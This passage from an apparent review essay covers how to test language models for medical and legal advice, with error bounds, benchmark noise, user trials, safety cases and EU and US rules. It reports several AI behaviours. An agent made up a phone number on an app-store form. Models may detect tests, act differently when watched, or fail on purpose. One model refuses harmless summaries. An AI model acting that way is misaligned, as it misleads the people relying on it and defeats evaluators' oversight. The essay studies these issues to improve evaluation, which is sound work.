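This suggests that much of the problem lay in an unstated priority, which is easier to fix than missing medical knowledge. But that doesn't explain everything, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than was possible using GPT-5-mini's probabilities at the same rate of false alarms. ChatGPT Health's exact configuration is also not public. The main analysis depends on the same four emergencies. A larger set that included less clear-cut cases gave similar results, though the models were somewhat worse at telling the cases apart.

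### Accuracy and dangerous errors

Exam scoring usually counts all wrong answers equally. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, had a radiologist mark which wrong answers to 200 multiple-choice questions could lead to serious harm or mismanagement. They tested 34 models under six conditions and called an error "dangerously overconfident" if it was risky and the model usually repeated it when asked again. The last column is calculated from their figures for the five conditions shown.

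| What the model received with the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerously overconfident errors | High-risk share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 45% |
| Text from one search of a radiology website | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 40% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 47% |
| A doctor's explanation supporting the right answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 44% |
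| The same explanation with a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 47% |

Wind and colleagues conclude that safety did not follow accuracy, but their averages support a milder claim. High-risk errors made up between 40% and 47% of all errors in every row, so when accuracy rose a lot, high-risk errors fell roughly in proportion to total errors. The exception was the multi-step search. It was more accurate than the simple search but produced slightly more high-risk errors and clearly more overconfident ones, so choosing between the two on accuracy alone would have meant picking the riskier system.

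Their study is more persuasive about where dangerous errors occur. On each of the 15 worst questions, 53% to 97% of the models made a high-risk error when they had no extra text. An average over 200 questions hides this, and so does asking several models for a second opinion, because they tend to fail on the same questions. The doctor's explanations show how much good evidence can help, but the doctor wrote them knowing the right answers, so no hospital could supply them in practice.

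### A second language and smaller models

Clinics without reliable internet access may run a small model on their own computer instead of using a leading model, and may use it in a language that its developers hardly tested. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, wrote 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. In one, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop treatment. The right answer is no, because the standard treatment takes six months.

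Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian guidelines on a scale from −1 (harmful) to 2 (correct). Five small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, while a leading Google model scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa. Some of the small models' failures were obvious, such as giving no answer or answering in Swahili. Others were fluent but wrong, which is worse for a patient who can't recognize the error.

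The exact scores mean little because there were so few questions and only one leading model. The second rater scored the small models at 0.18 in Hausa instead of −0.03, and the two raters often disagreed about whether an answer was harmful. But both found a large difference between the small models and the leading one. The two small models with extra medical training did no better in Hausa than the other small models.

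### The version that developers can ship

The model in a finished product may also differ from the one in the developer's test report. Apple lets other companies use its language model of about 3 billion parameters in their apps. The model runs on the user's device, usually with nothing to check its output. Apple's published results are for adapted versions that outside developers can't use. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) therefore tests the version developers can ship.

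The model confidently made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about something that doesn't exist, compared with 7% to 26% for three other small models. It also refused to summarise 18% of 310 harmless texts, while the other three refused none. On factual questions, its stated confidence averaged almost 99%, whether the answers were right or wrong.

Pandey and colleagues found that an app can reduce confident inventions, without access to the model's internals, by asking the same question several times and withholding the answer if the replies disagree. In their test, this cut confident inventions from 75% to 3%, but it required more computation and left more questions unanswered. None of the questions specifically tested medical or legal advice, so the rates don't carry over to those uses, but an app for patients could be built on this same model.

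### Legal research

Law has fewer controlled studies than medicine, but *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues, tested commercial research tools for lawyers. Vendors had advertised such tools as avoiding invented citations. The researchers registered their design in advance, asked each tool more than 200 legal questions and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it.

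Lexis+ AI gave such answers to about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research to about 33%, with margins of error of roughly 5 and 7 points. GPT-4 without a legal database did worse than either, although OpenAI had reported in 2023 that the model passed a simulated bar exam. Some of the questions contained false premises, so the rates for a lawyer's ordinary work may be lower. The tools have also changed since 2024.

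A lawyer can at least look up a cited case, but people who represent themselves may not know how. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shah and Levy, which found that generative AI has substantially increased the number of people representing themselves in US federal civil courts. The study didn't measure how often the advice they got was wrong.

### Model, user or test?

Researchers can only tell where a gap comes from if they change one thing at a time. Gabriel and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed the model, and most of the failures in Hausa disappeared. Those failures, like the fabrications from Apple's model, come from the model, and a better one can fix them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues changed only how the models had to answer, and the failure rate went from 21% to 50%, so that difference comes from the test. The gap between exam scores and practice scores in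 Gong's review mixes the two causes, since both the questions and the scoring changed.

Bean and colleagues tested the same models with and without a human user, so the drop in performance they found comes from the interaction. Blaming users for it would be misleading. Doctors ask about symptoms because they don't expect patients to know which ones matter. A model could do the same, and could give one clear recommendation instead of two or three possibilities. Developers can change how their models behave much more easily than they can train the public. The Kenyan officers' response to good warnings is a similar problem, though training or a better screen design may be part of the solution.

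One gap in the triage results belongs to none of the three. If nobody has decided how many needless hospital visits are acceptable to catch one emergency, even a model with perfect medical knowledge can only guess when to send a patient to hospital, and examiners have no basis for marking that guess right or wrong. The clinic or company that uses the model has to set this tradeoff before it can test whether the model follows it.

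## How many tests would show that serious errors are rare?

A clinic that has decided which errors it can't accept must then find out how often a model makes them, and most tests are too short to show this. A model that makes a serious error on 2% of questions has a 13% chance of answering 100 questions without a serious error.

### The bound for zero failures

Suppose the chance of a serious error is p on every question, and the questions are independent of each other. The chance of n clean answers in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that could still plausibly produce a clean test:

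$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the true error rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of such tests would be free of errors, so statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper bound. In medicine, this shortcut is called the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1997 paper that recommended it to emergency doctors because the usual formulas fail for events that haven't happened yet. For example, the usual formula for standard error gives zero for a perfect score.

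| Clean answers | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors per million answers at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.00010% | 1 |

A service that gives 1,000 test answers without a serious error could still make about 3,000 serious errors when it answers a million questions in use. The true number may be far lower, but the test can't show that. To show that a service will average less than one serious error over its lifetime, testers need about three times as many test answers, all without a serious error, as the service will ever give in use.

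Perfect scores on short tests are therefore weak evidence of reliability. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) mentions that GPT-5.2 got every problem right on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The competition has only 30 problems, so the upper bound on the error rate is about 9.5%.

A model's true error rate also has to be well below the required rate for the model to have a good chance of passing. If the requirement is 1 in 10,000 and the true rate is 1 in 20,000, the chance of 30,000 answers without a serious error is only 22%. If testers allow one error, they need about 47,000 answers to reach the same bound.

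The number of test cases rises again when testers must rule out several kinds of error. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives 2,995 as the number of clean cases needed to show an error rate below 0.1%. It also lists seven things that a program reading financial documents must get right, such as the amount, the currency and the period. To be 95% confident about all seven at once, testers need about 4,940 clean cases for each, using the simplest correction.

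### When the bound fails

The calculation assumes independent trials, questions drawn from real use, correct grading and an unchanged model. Each of these assumptions can fail when testing a language model.

A tester who writes 50 cases and rewords each one 20 times has 1,000 trials, but they may provide little more evidence than 50 would. If the model always treats the versions of a case alike, the bound on the error rate is 5.8% rather than 0.3%. The test of ChatGPT Health had this weakness because it used 64 variants of only four emergencies.

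In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) stress that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. Suppose 2% of a clinic's patients write in a language that the test left out. The model might fail all of them, which would make its overall error rate 2% even if it had answered 30,000 English test questions without a serious error.

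Graders can miss errors too. If they notice only half of the serious ones, 1,000 answers without a detected error give an upper bound of 0.6% on the serious error rate. Missed errors are more likely when another language model does the grading, since it may get the same questions wrong. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) shows how testers can combine an automatic grader with a smaller number of reliable checks and keep a valid guarantee. The paper also allows for test questions that differ from real use, but only if the testers know how they differ.

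The model may change after the test. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how models apply rules with exceptions, reports that several results for leading models did not replicate six weeks later with the same prompt and test program. Unrecorded settings may explain part of this, because one of the earlier figures did not come from any published script. Either way, the system a buyer uses is no longer the one that was tested. Deliberate repairs also change the system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and that only another long run without failures gives confidence in the fix.

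The formula also assumes that testers choose the length of the test in advance. A model with an error rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of giving 2,995 answers without an error. A developer who discards each failed run and starts again has a 51% chance of at least one error-free run in 14 attempts.

### Wrong answers in the key

Label noise limits how low an error rate a test can demonstrate. If the answer key is wrong on 10 of 1,000 items, a perfect model will seem to make ten errors, which gives an upper bound of about 1.7% on its error rate. No model could be shown to have an error rate well below 1% on this test unless someone rechecked the items.

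Rechecking the ten disagreements takes little work and would show that the perfect model was right on all of them. But a model can also give the same wrong answer as the key, so testers have to recheck a random sample of the items on which the two agree. The rule of three applies to this sample as well, so finding no errors in 300 items would only show that fewer than about 1% of the agreements are mistaken.

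### The errors that remained after cleaning

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned parts of 15 older benchmarks to find out whether the last few errors were real model errors. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected any question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the answer key and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. For example, one GSM8K problem starts with ten cattle stalls and later has twenty.

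They then counted the errors of 24 models from January 2025 or earlier. The last two columns give the best result on each cleaned test and the bound that follows from it.

| Test | Questions left | Average errors before cleaning | Average errors after | Fewest errors by any model | 95% upper bound for that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic) | 273 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 0 | 1.1% |
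| GSM8K | 274 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 1 | 1.7% |
| Winograd schemas | 195 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 3 | about 4% |

About three quarters of the apparent errors on SVAMP were due to faults in the benchmark, while nine in ten of those on the Winograd schemas were real mistakes by the models. In one schema, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

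Some failures followed a pattern that an average would not show. When Vendrow and colleagues asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. An earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division when it was already a whole number, and did so in 20% of problems whose answer was a prime number.

The study is convincing evidence that models made real errors on "saturated" tests, as well as being marked wrong because of bad labels. The cleaned tests are too short to show that any model was highly reliable, and picking the best of 24 models makes the bounds in the table slightly too favourable. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that a model with no errors on 100 questions may not differ much from one with a 1% error rate. Some faulty questions may also remain, since the researchers checked only questions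 that at least one model got wrong. The cleaned tests also leave out ambiguous questions, which real users do ask.

Harder tests of newer models have the same problem. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts rechecked six physics benchmarks and attributed 63% of the error cases they audited to flaws in the benchmarks. On the corrected questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved over 90% of every set in at least one of four attempts. Although this is good evidence of ability, it is poor evidence of reliability, because a model with an independent 50% chance of being right on each attempt would score about 94% by this measure. The study recommends using the average over single attempts as a guide to reliability.

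### Finding rare failures with fewer tests

Testers can save effort if they know where a model tends to fail. Kim and colleagues turned nine GSM8K problems into templates, changed the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each, and tested three small models on them. The failures clustered on a few values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one example, it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

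Their method starts with a small batch of tests, finds the values that go with failures, and then tests those values more often. To keep the estimate fair, it gives each failure a weight:

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Here fᵢ is 1 if test i fails and 0 otherwise, P is how often such a question normally occurs, and Q is how often the testers chose it. If a value normally appears in 5% of questions and the testers raise this to 50%, each failure on a question with that value counts as a tenth of a failure. In the best case, the method needed 1/156 as many model runs as ordinary sampling for an equally precise estimate.

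On one template, with the majority answer of 16 attempts counted, gpt-oss-20b made 254 errors per million questions and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B made 614. On an ordinary test of 1,000 questions, each model would more likely than not get a perfect score, so the test would usually not reveal the difference.

The method suits arithmetic because a program can generate the questions and check the answers, which it cannot do for patients' descriptions of their symptoms. The method also requires testers to know how often each kind of question occurs in use, and they do not know this for symptom descriptions.

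In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict failures before they occur. They estimate how likely each test question is to produce a harmful answer, such as help with making a dangerous chemical. The highest of these probabilities follows a regular upward trend as they try more questions, and they extend that trend to forecast what would happen with up to 1,000 times as many. A developer can treat a forecast of failures as a warning, but a forecast that failures will stay rare is reliable only if the trend continues beyond the data.

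Li and colleagues estimate how likely the next answer is to contain a kind of failure that nobody has seen, because developers can repair or plan for the known kinds. The classic Good-Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of trials. If 12 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 10,000 sessions, the chance of a new kind in the next session is about 0.12%. Li and colleagues' version stays valid even if the developer checks the result after every session and stops testing as soon as it is low enough. In tests on records of real coding sessions, it gave tighter bounds than simpler methods. But it counts all new failures equally, so a low estimate doesn't rule out a rare and disastrous one.

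### The older argument from software engineering

Engineers reached the limits of this kind of testing long before it was applied to language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The expected time to the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

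Finding and fixing faults doesn't reduce the required testing time enough. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military control program whose average time between failures grew 3.7-fold while the total testing time grew almost 12-fold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the ones that remain are harder and harder to find.

They also calculate how far a clean record can be trusted. If someone starts with no idea how reliable a system is and sees no failure in time t₀, the chance that it also runs without failure for a further time t is

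$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

If we count questions instead of hours, a system that has answered 1,000 questions without a serious error has an even chance of answering the next 1,000 without one. Its chance of answering the next million without one is about 0.1%. The exact figures depend on how one represents having "no idea", but Littlewood and Strigini argue that no reasonable choice closes a gap of several orders of magnitude. Other evidence, such as the development team's record, helps less than people hope. Littlewood again calls the reliability levels that engineers can justify scientifically "relatively modest" in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*.

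One popular remedy was to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone. Wind and colleagues found the same with medical questions, so a hospital that wants the error rate of two language models used together has to test the pair and can't just multiply their separate error rates.

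The comparison with aircraft is too pessimistic in one respect, because a company can run thousands of copies of a language model at once, whereas an hour of flight takes an hour to test unless engineers can speed up the system. Running 30,000 questions is therefore easy, but checking the answers would take a doctor 1,000 hours at two minutes each. That is expensive but possible, though showing that errors are as rare as one in a billion remains infeasible.

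According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software with the strictest safety requirements, but also recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate very high reliability.

### Do most uses need such low rates?

Butler and Finelli saw two options and liked neither. Engineers could accept higher failure rates, or they could stop trying to measure the rates by experiment. Accepting higher failure rates is reasonable for many uses of language models. If a model drafts appointment letters, for example, its errors are rarely fatal and staff can correct them.

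People also make mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk to patients because human surgeons fail fairly often. If staff make a serious error in 1% of cases, 299 clean cases are enough to show that a model does better. This is a much easier target than 1 in 10,000, but someone has to measure the staff's error rate on similar cases first. The errors may also be distributed differently, because a fault in a widely used model can affect patients in every hospital that uses it, while a careless doctor harms only their own patients.

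Review can lower the number of errors that do harm. If a model makes a serious error in 1 of 1,000 answers and reviewers catch 90% of them, 1 answer in 10,000 gets through with a serious error. The hospital can then test the model for the 1-in-1,000 rate, which takes about 3,000 answers without a serious error, instead of the 30,000 needed to show a rate of 1 in 10,000. It also has to measure how many errors reviewers catch, for instance by planting a few hundred and counting how many they find, though real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. In the study of Apple's on-device model, Pandey and colleagues trained a program to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones by 15 visible features, such as length and hedging, and it did barely better than chance. Reviewers of such a model would have to check the facts, because they could tell almost nothing from the wording.

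A model can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Pandey and colleagues withheld an answer when repeated attempts disagreed, which raised the accuracy of the remaining answers from 43% to 83% but still left 17% of them wrong. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this is because repetition filters out random slips but not consistent errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer for 2/7 of 84 each time, its attempts agree and the answer is not withheld.

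Monitoring after release supplies the very large samples that no test can. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches. Records from many switches in service reportedly showed that they met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, but then there was a large outage in January 1990. Monitoring also misses errors that nobody reports, and the first users bear the risk while the evidence accumulates.

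A clinic can reduce that risk by having doctors check each of the first 3,000 answers before a patient sees it. The questions would come from the clinic's own patients, so they would be more representative than any benchmark. If the doctors found no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be 0.1% for that model with those patients, and the clinic would have to start the count again after the next update.

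## What evidence should be required before deployment?

Tests can't show in advance that a model will almost never make a serious error, so whoever decides whether to release it has to accept weaker evidence. Researchers disagree about what evidence should be enough. Some would accept near-perfect scores on an old, easy task, while others want trials with the people who will use the system.

### Mastery of the task

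Ashury-Tahan and colleagues make the least demanding proposal. They treat very high performance on a task as a sign that a model is ready to do it, though not for every use. They write that today's hardest benchmarks probably don't cover tasks suitable for sensitive fields, and look instead to older tasks that researchers abandoned once models did well on them.

The best argument for relying on benchmark scores alone is that it saves money, because the scores already exist. A company that wants to sort customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones hardly needs a trial. A hospital might reason the same way about a small part of a larger system, such as the component that recognises which language a patient is writing in.

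But few high-stakes jobs match an old benchmark, and even on film reviews the models' answers sometimes changed with the form of the question. The experiments also left out models that use tools. Rare errors can be harmful even when the task is easy. If the hospital's system mistakes Hausa for Swahili, a patient may get advice they can't read.

### Tests built from a theory of the ability

*Designing a strong test for measuring true common-sense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2022) argues that question-answering benchmarks don't capture the full complexity of common sense, and calls for more comprehensive tests that start from a theory of what common sense consists of.

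Their group's own benchmark, TG-CSR, shows what this involves. It uses a theory by Andrew Gordon and Jerry Hobbs, who studied planning strategies in ten fields, found 988 terms common to all of them, and grouped the terms into 48 areas such as time, space and emotions. Santos, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Semantic Evaluation of Machine Common Sense*, chose nine of these areas and wrote questions for each. In one question, a woman called Chloe is planning a trip to Europe, and the model must judge how she felt after removing the French destinations. It accepts or rejects each of ten feelings, such as "sad", "excited" and "conflicted". A low score on these questions points to a weakness with emotions, whereas a low score on Social IQA is harder to interpret because, as Santos and colleagues object, that benchmark covers many abilities without clearly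 defining them.

For someone planning a high-stakes use, a theory is mainly useful for showing what a test leaves out. Medical exams, for example, skip the stage where a patient has to work out what to mention. A theory of the whole consultation would include that stage, so an examiner could see that no question covered it.

A theory can also be wrong or incomplete. Santos and colleagues chose eight of their nine areas partly because people had agreed well when using them as labels, but an area that is easy to label isn't necessarily important. Although TG-CSR started from a theory, the six laboratory annotators in the noise audit often disagreed about how to answer its items. A good theory strengthens the case that a test measures the right ability, but we need outcomes from clinics to know whether its scores predict what happens there.

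### Trials on the model of medicines

Adam Mahdi of the Oxford Internet Institute wants AI systems for healthcare to go through something like the clinical trials for new medicines. He was the senior author of a study in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, he says that standardised tests alone can't show whether these systems are safe for the public, and calls for tests with "diverse, real users". Rebecca Payne, a family doctor and the study's lead medical practitioner, adds that AI isn't ready to take on a doctor's role.

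The study's results are the best argument for requiring tests with real users before deployment, because performance on exam questions and with simulated patients had not predicted how badly people would do with the models' help.

The comparison with medicines can support very different requirements, however. Mahdi's study took about three months and used volunteers with invented symptoms, so it resembles an early drug trial more than the large trials that come before approval. The Kenyan trial followed more than 9,000 real patients and still couldn't establish whether the tool reduced treatment failures. Requiring a volunteer study before release would be a modest burden for a large developer, but requiring proof that a product improves health could delay it for years.

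### Can a trial keep up with the models?

Developers replace their models every few months, whereas a medicine stays the same molecule after its trial. All three models in the Oxford study were out of date by the time the results appeared in 2026. ChatGPT Health came out in January 2026, and Yamin and colleagues report that by late July the version Ramaswamy and colleagues had tested was no longer publicly accessible.

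Supporters of trials have some good replies. Trials partly measure how people behave, which doesn't change with each release. Patients will probably keep leaving out symptoms they don't know are important, whichever model they use. A clinic can also keep using the version it tested for as long as the vendor offers it. A minor update may need only a quick check that the new version behaves like the old one. This last reply is the weakest, because the Oxford study found that two common quick checks could not replace trials.

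Waiting also has a cost. Suppose that 1,000 people a year in some region have a medical emergency, and 400 of them stay at home. A chatbot might reduce that number to 200, or it might wrongly reassure people and raise it to 500. If the chance that it helps is 60%, releasing it now would prevent an average of 80 such cases a year:

$$0.6 \times 200 - 0.4 \times 100 = 80$$

Delaying release for a year to run a trial gives up those 80 cases. But if the trial reliably identifies a harmful chatbot and prevents its release, it avoids an average of 40 cases in each later year, which makes up for the delay after two years of use. It takes longer if monitoring would have exposed a harmful chatbot anyway. The result also depends heavily on the 60%, which is a guess until someone runs a test.

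The case for early release is strongest where people would otherwise get no help at all. The British participants could search the web, and did at least as well that way. Places with few doctors come closer to having no alternative, but they can also be where testing is most needed, because people there often write in languages that developers have hardly tested, and the small models that run without the internet did very badly in Hausa.

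People who favour early release also argue that monitoring a system in use produces evidence that no earlier test can. But if a chatbot tells a patient to rest at home and the patient collapses the next day, the chatbot's records won't include the collapse. Monitoring also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot unless there is a comparison group. In the Chinese hospital trial, a randomly chosen half of the patients were offered the chatbot, and the other half served as the comparison group. Any service that expands gradually could likewise choose at random who gets access first.

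### Long, realistic tasks examined closely

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) propose giving an AI agent one long task in the real world and studying closely what it does. An agent is a model that acts on its own, for example by using a browser or running programs. They argue that a benchmark can overstate ability, because developers can train for any task defined precisely enough to be graded automatically. It can also understate ability when an agent fails for an irrelevant reason, such as being blocked by a CAPTCHA. In an open-world evaluation, a person can remove such obstacles.

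For their first test, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 create a simple iPhone app for breathing exercises and publish it in the App Store. The agent built the app, wrote a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. People intervened five times. Four of the interventions were due to Apple's rules or a software crash, but the fifth was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details it already had. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied.

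The agent's log, unlike its successful outcome, showed that it had made up a phone number for Apple's form. Earlier in the run it had asked for help with the login details, so its behaviour was hard to predict. Apple also approved the app even though it had a sound switch that did nothing.

One success in one attempt is good evidence that agents could soon publish apps in large numbers, and Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before they announced the result. The result is much weaker evidence of reliability, because the 95% lower bound on the success rate is only 5%. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, and they say that such tests can't cleanly rank models. They aim to provide an early warning by finding out what an agent can do under favourable conditions.

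A hospital has the opposite concern, since it needs to know how often a system fails under ordinary conditions. But it can also benefit from reading logs closely, because a medical assistant that invents a missing detail instead of asking for it could still score well on a test that checks only the final advice. Bean and colleagues learned a lot about why users did badly from reading just 30 conversations. Kapoor and colleagues also recommend stating in advance what a success would prove, recording every human intervention, and using a second program to monitor the run for problems, all of which would be useful in a hospital too. Close reading takes expert time, and the logs of a long run can be far too large for anyone to read in full.

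### Models that recognise tests

Advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and they may then behave differently. Kapoor and colleagues cite work by Anthropic, OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research that documents this over several generations of models. Kapoor and colleagues told their own agent about the test. They reason that a capable model would probably have guessed anyway, and that a published app proves the agent's ability whether or not it knew about the test.

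That argument works for successes but not for error rates, because a model might be more careful in a test than in use, or might fail a test on purpose. What testers tell the model can also change the result. Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that avoidable requests for help would count against it, and they suspect that this encouraged it to invent the phone number. A clinic can partly check for such effects by mixing test cases into ordinary traffic and comparing the error rate on them with the rate in the earlier test. If the model does clearly worse in ordinary traffic, the earlier test was too favourable.

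### Assurance arguments

Each kind of evidence has gaps, so engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways combine several kinds in a safety case. This is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a specific use and setting, with evidence for every step. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed that AI developers write safety cases before releasing powerful models. A developer could argue, for example, that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, or that safeguards would stop it from doing so.

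A simple version for a medical chatbot might claim that no more than 5 in 10,000 users will have an emergency that the service misses. The argument could have three steps. Clinic records show that 2% of users have an emergency, tests show that the chatbot misses at most 5% of emergencies, and a separate program that scans messages for danger signs catches half of those misses:

$$0.02 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.0005$$

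The weak point of the argument, once it is written out, is that the program may catch half of all emergencies but far fewer of the ones that the chatbot misses, since both can fail on an unusual description. If it catches only a fifth of them, the figure rises to 8 in 10,000 and the claim fails. The operator can check this before release by running the program on the emergencies that the chatbot missed in testing. Even if the operator is 95% sure of each of the three steps, the chance that all three are right could be as low as 85%.

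The main objection to safety cases is that people write them to defend a decision they have already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people responsible for it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An independent reviewer whose job is to refute the argument reduces this risk. A safety case still depends on its evidence, so it doesn't replace any of the tests.

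### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal rules on this question, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit and the emergency triage of patients, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A chatbot that advises patients on how urgently they need care could fall into either group, depending on its intended purpose.

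The current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires providers, the companies that put a system on the market, to test it before release against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance and suited to its intended purpose. The remaining risk must be acceptable, and providers must also take account of what they learn from monitoring after release. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, a system must have an appropriate level of accuracy and handle errors as well as possible, including those arising from its interaction with people. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

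A score on a general benchmark would not meet these requirements alone. A high MMLU score does not show that a system can decide who needs an ambulance, and a test with one wording per question is weak evidence of how the system handles people's mistakes. A benchmark built for the intended use could form a large part of the evidence. Requiring providers to set thresholds before testing also stops them from running ten tests and then choosing the most flattering one.

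Neither article gives any numbers, which is their weak point. Providers choose their own measures and thresholds, and for most uses in Annex III they also assess their own compliance. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps updated.

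The postponement also affects which systems the rules cover. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company can therefore avoid the testing requirements for a time by releasing its product early. For chatbots, much will depend on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change.

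The 2026 regulation also lets providers test AI in medical devices and similar products under real-world conditions before release, with safeguards. The Act had allowed such testing only for the uses in Annex III.

### What US rules ask for

In the United States, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. A 2016 law exempts some software for health professionals if they can review the basis of its recommendations themselves. That exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients. A chatbot that offers only general health information may still fall outside the rules, so how the maker describes a product can matter as much as how people use it.

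When a device needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency looks at evidence about that device and its intended use. The maker often has to show that the device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market, which a general benchmark score would not show. Since 2022, the law has also let makers submit a plan for future changes with the device. If the FDA approves the plan, they can make those changes without a new application each time. This partly addresses the problem of models being replaced before their trials end, because the plan can specify the tests that each new version must pass.

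The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance for companies. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) asks them to show that a system is valid and reliable, and to document how far the results apply beyond the test conditions. Its 2024 supplement on generative AI warns against drawing broad conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests. A company that reported only a benchmark score would not be following this guidance.

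Benchmarks have a more direct role in national security. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that US agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking leading models. Such a process can quickly become outdated. David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, says in the same article that the firm's agents beat every public benchmark of hacking ability within four weeks.

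### A worked case: advising patients on urgency

Suppose a group of clinics wants a chatbot to tell patients whether to go to hospital now, see a doctor soon or look after themselves at home. The clinics could proceed in six steps, each combining evidence they can collect with a decision that evidence cannot settle.

| Step | What evidence can show | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the use and the tolerable error | How full the local emergency departments are, and how much harm late treatment does | How many needless visits are worth accepting to catch one emergency |
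| 2. Test with representative and altered questions | How often the chatbot misses emergencies or raises false alarms | The right answer in borderline cases |
| 3. Test with users | Whether people choose better care than they do with their usual sources | How large an improvement is enough |
| 4. Deploy in a limited way | Which errors staff catch, and how patients fare with and without the chatbot | Which patients should face the risk first |
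| 5. Monitor | What happened to patients who were told to stay at home | When to pause the service |
| 6. Retest after each model change | Which answers changed, and whether they improved | Which new errors are acceptable in return for fixing old ones |

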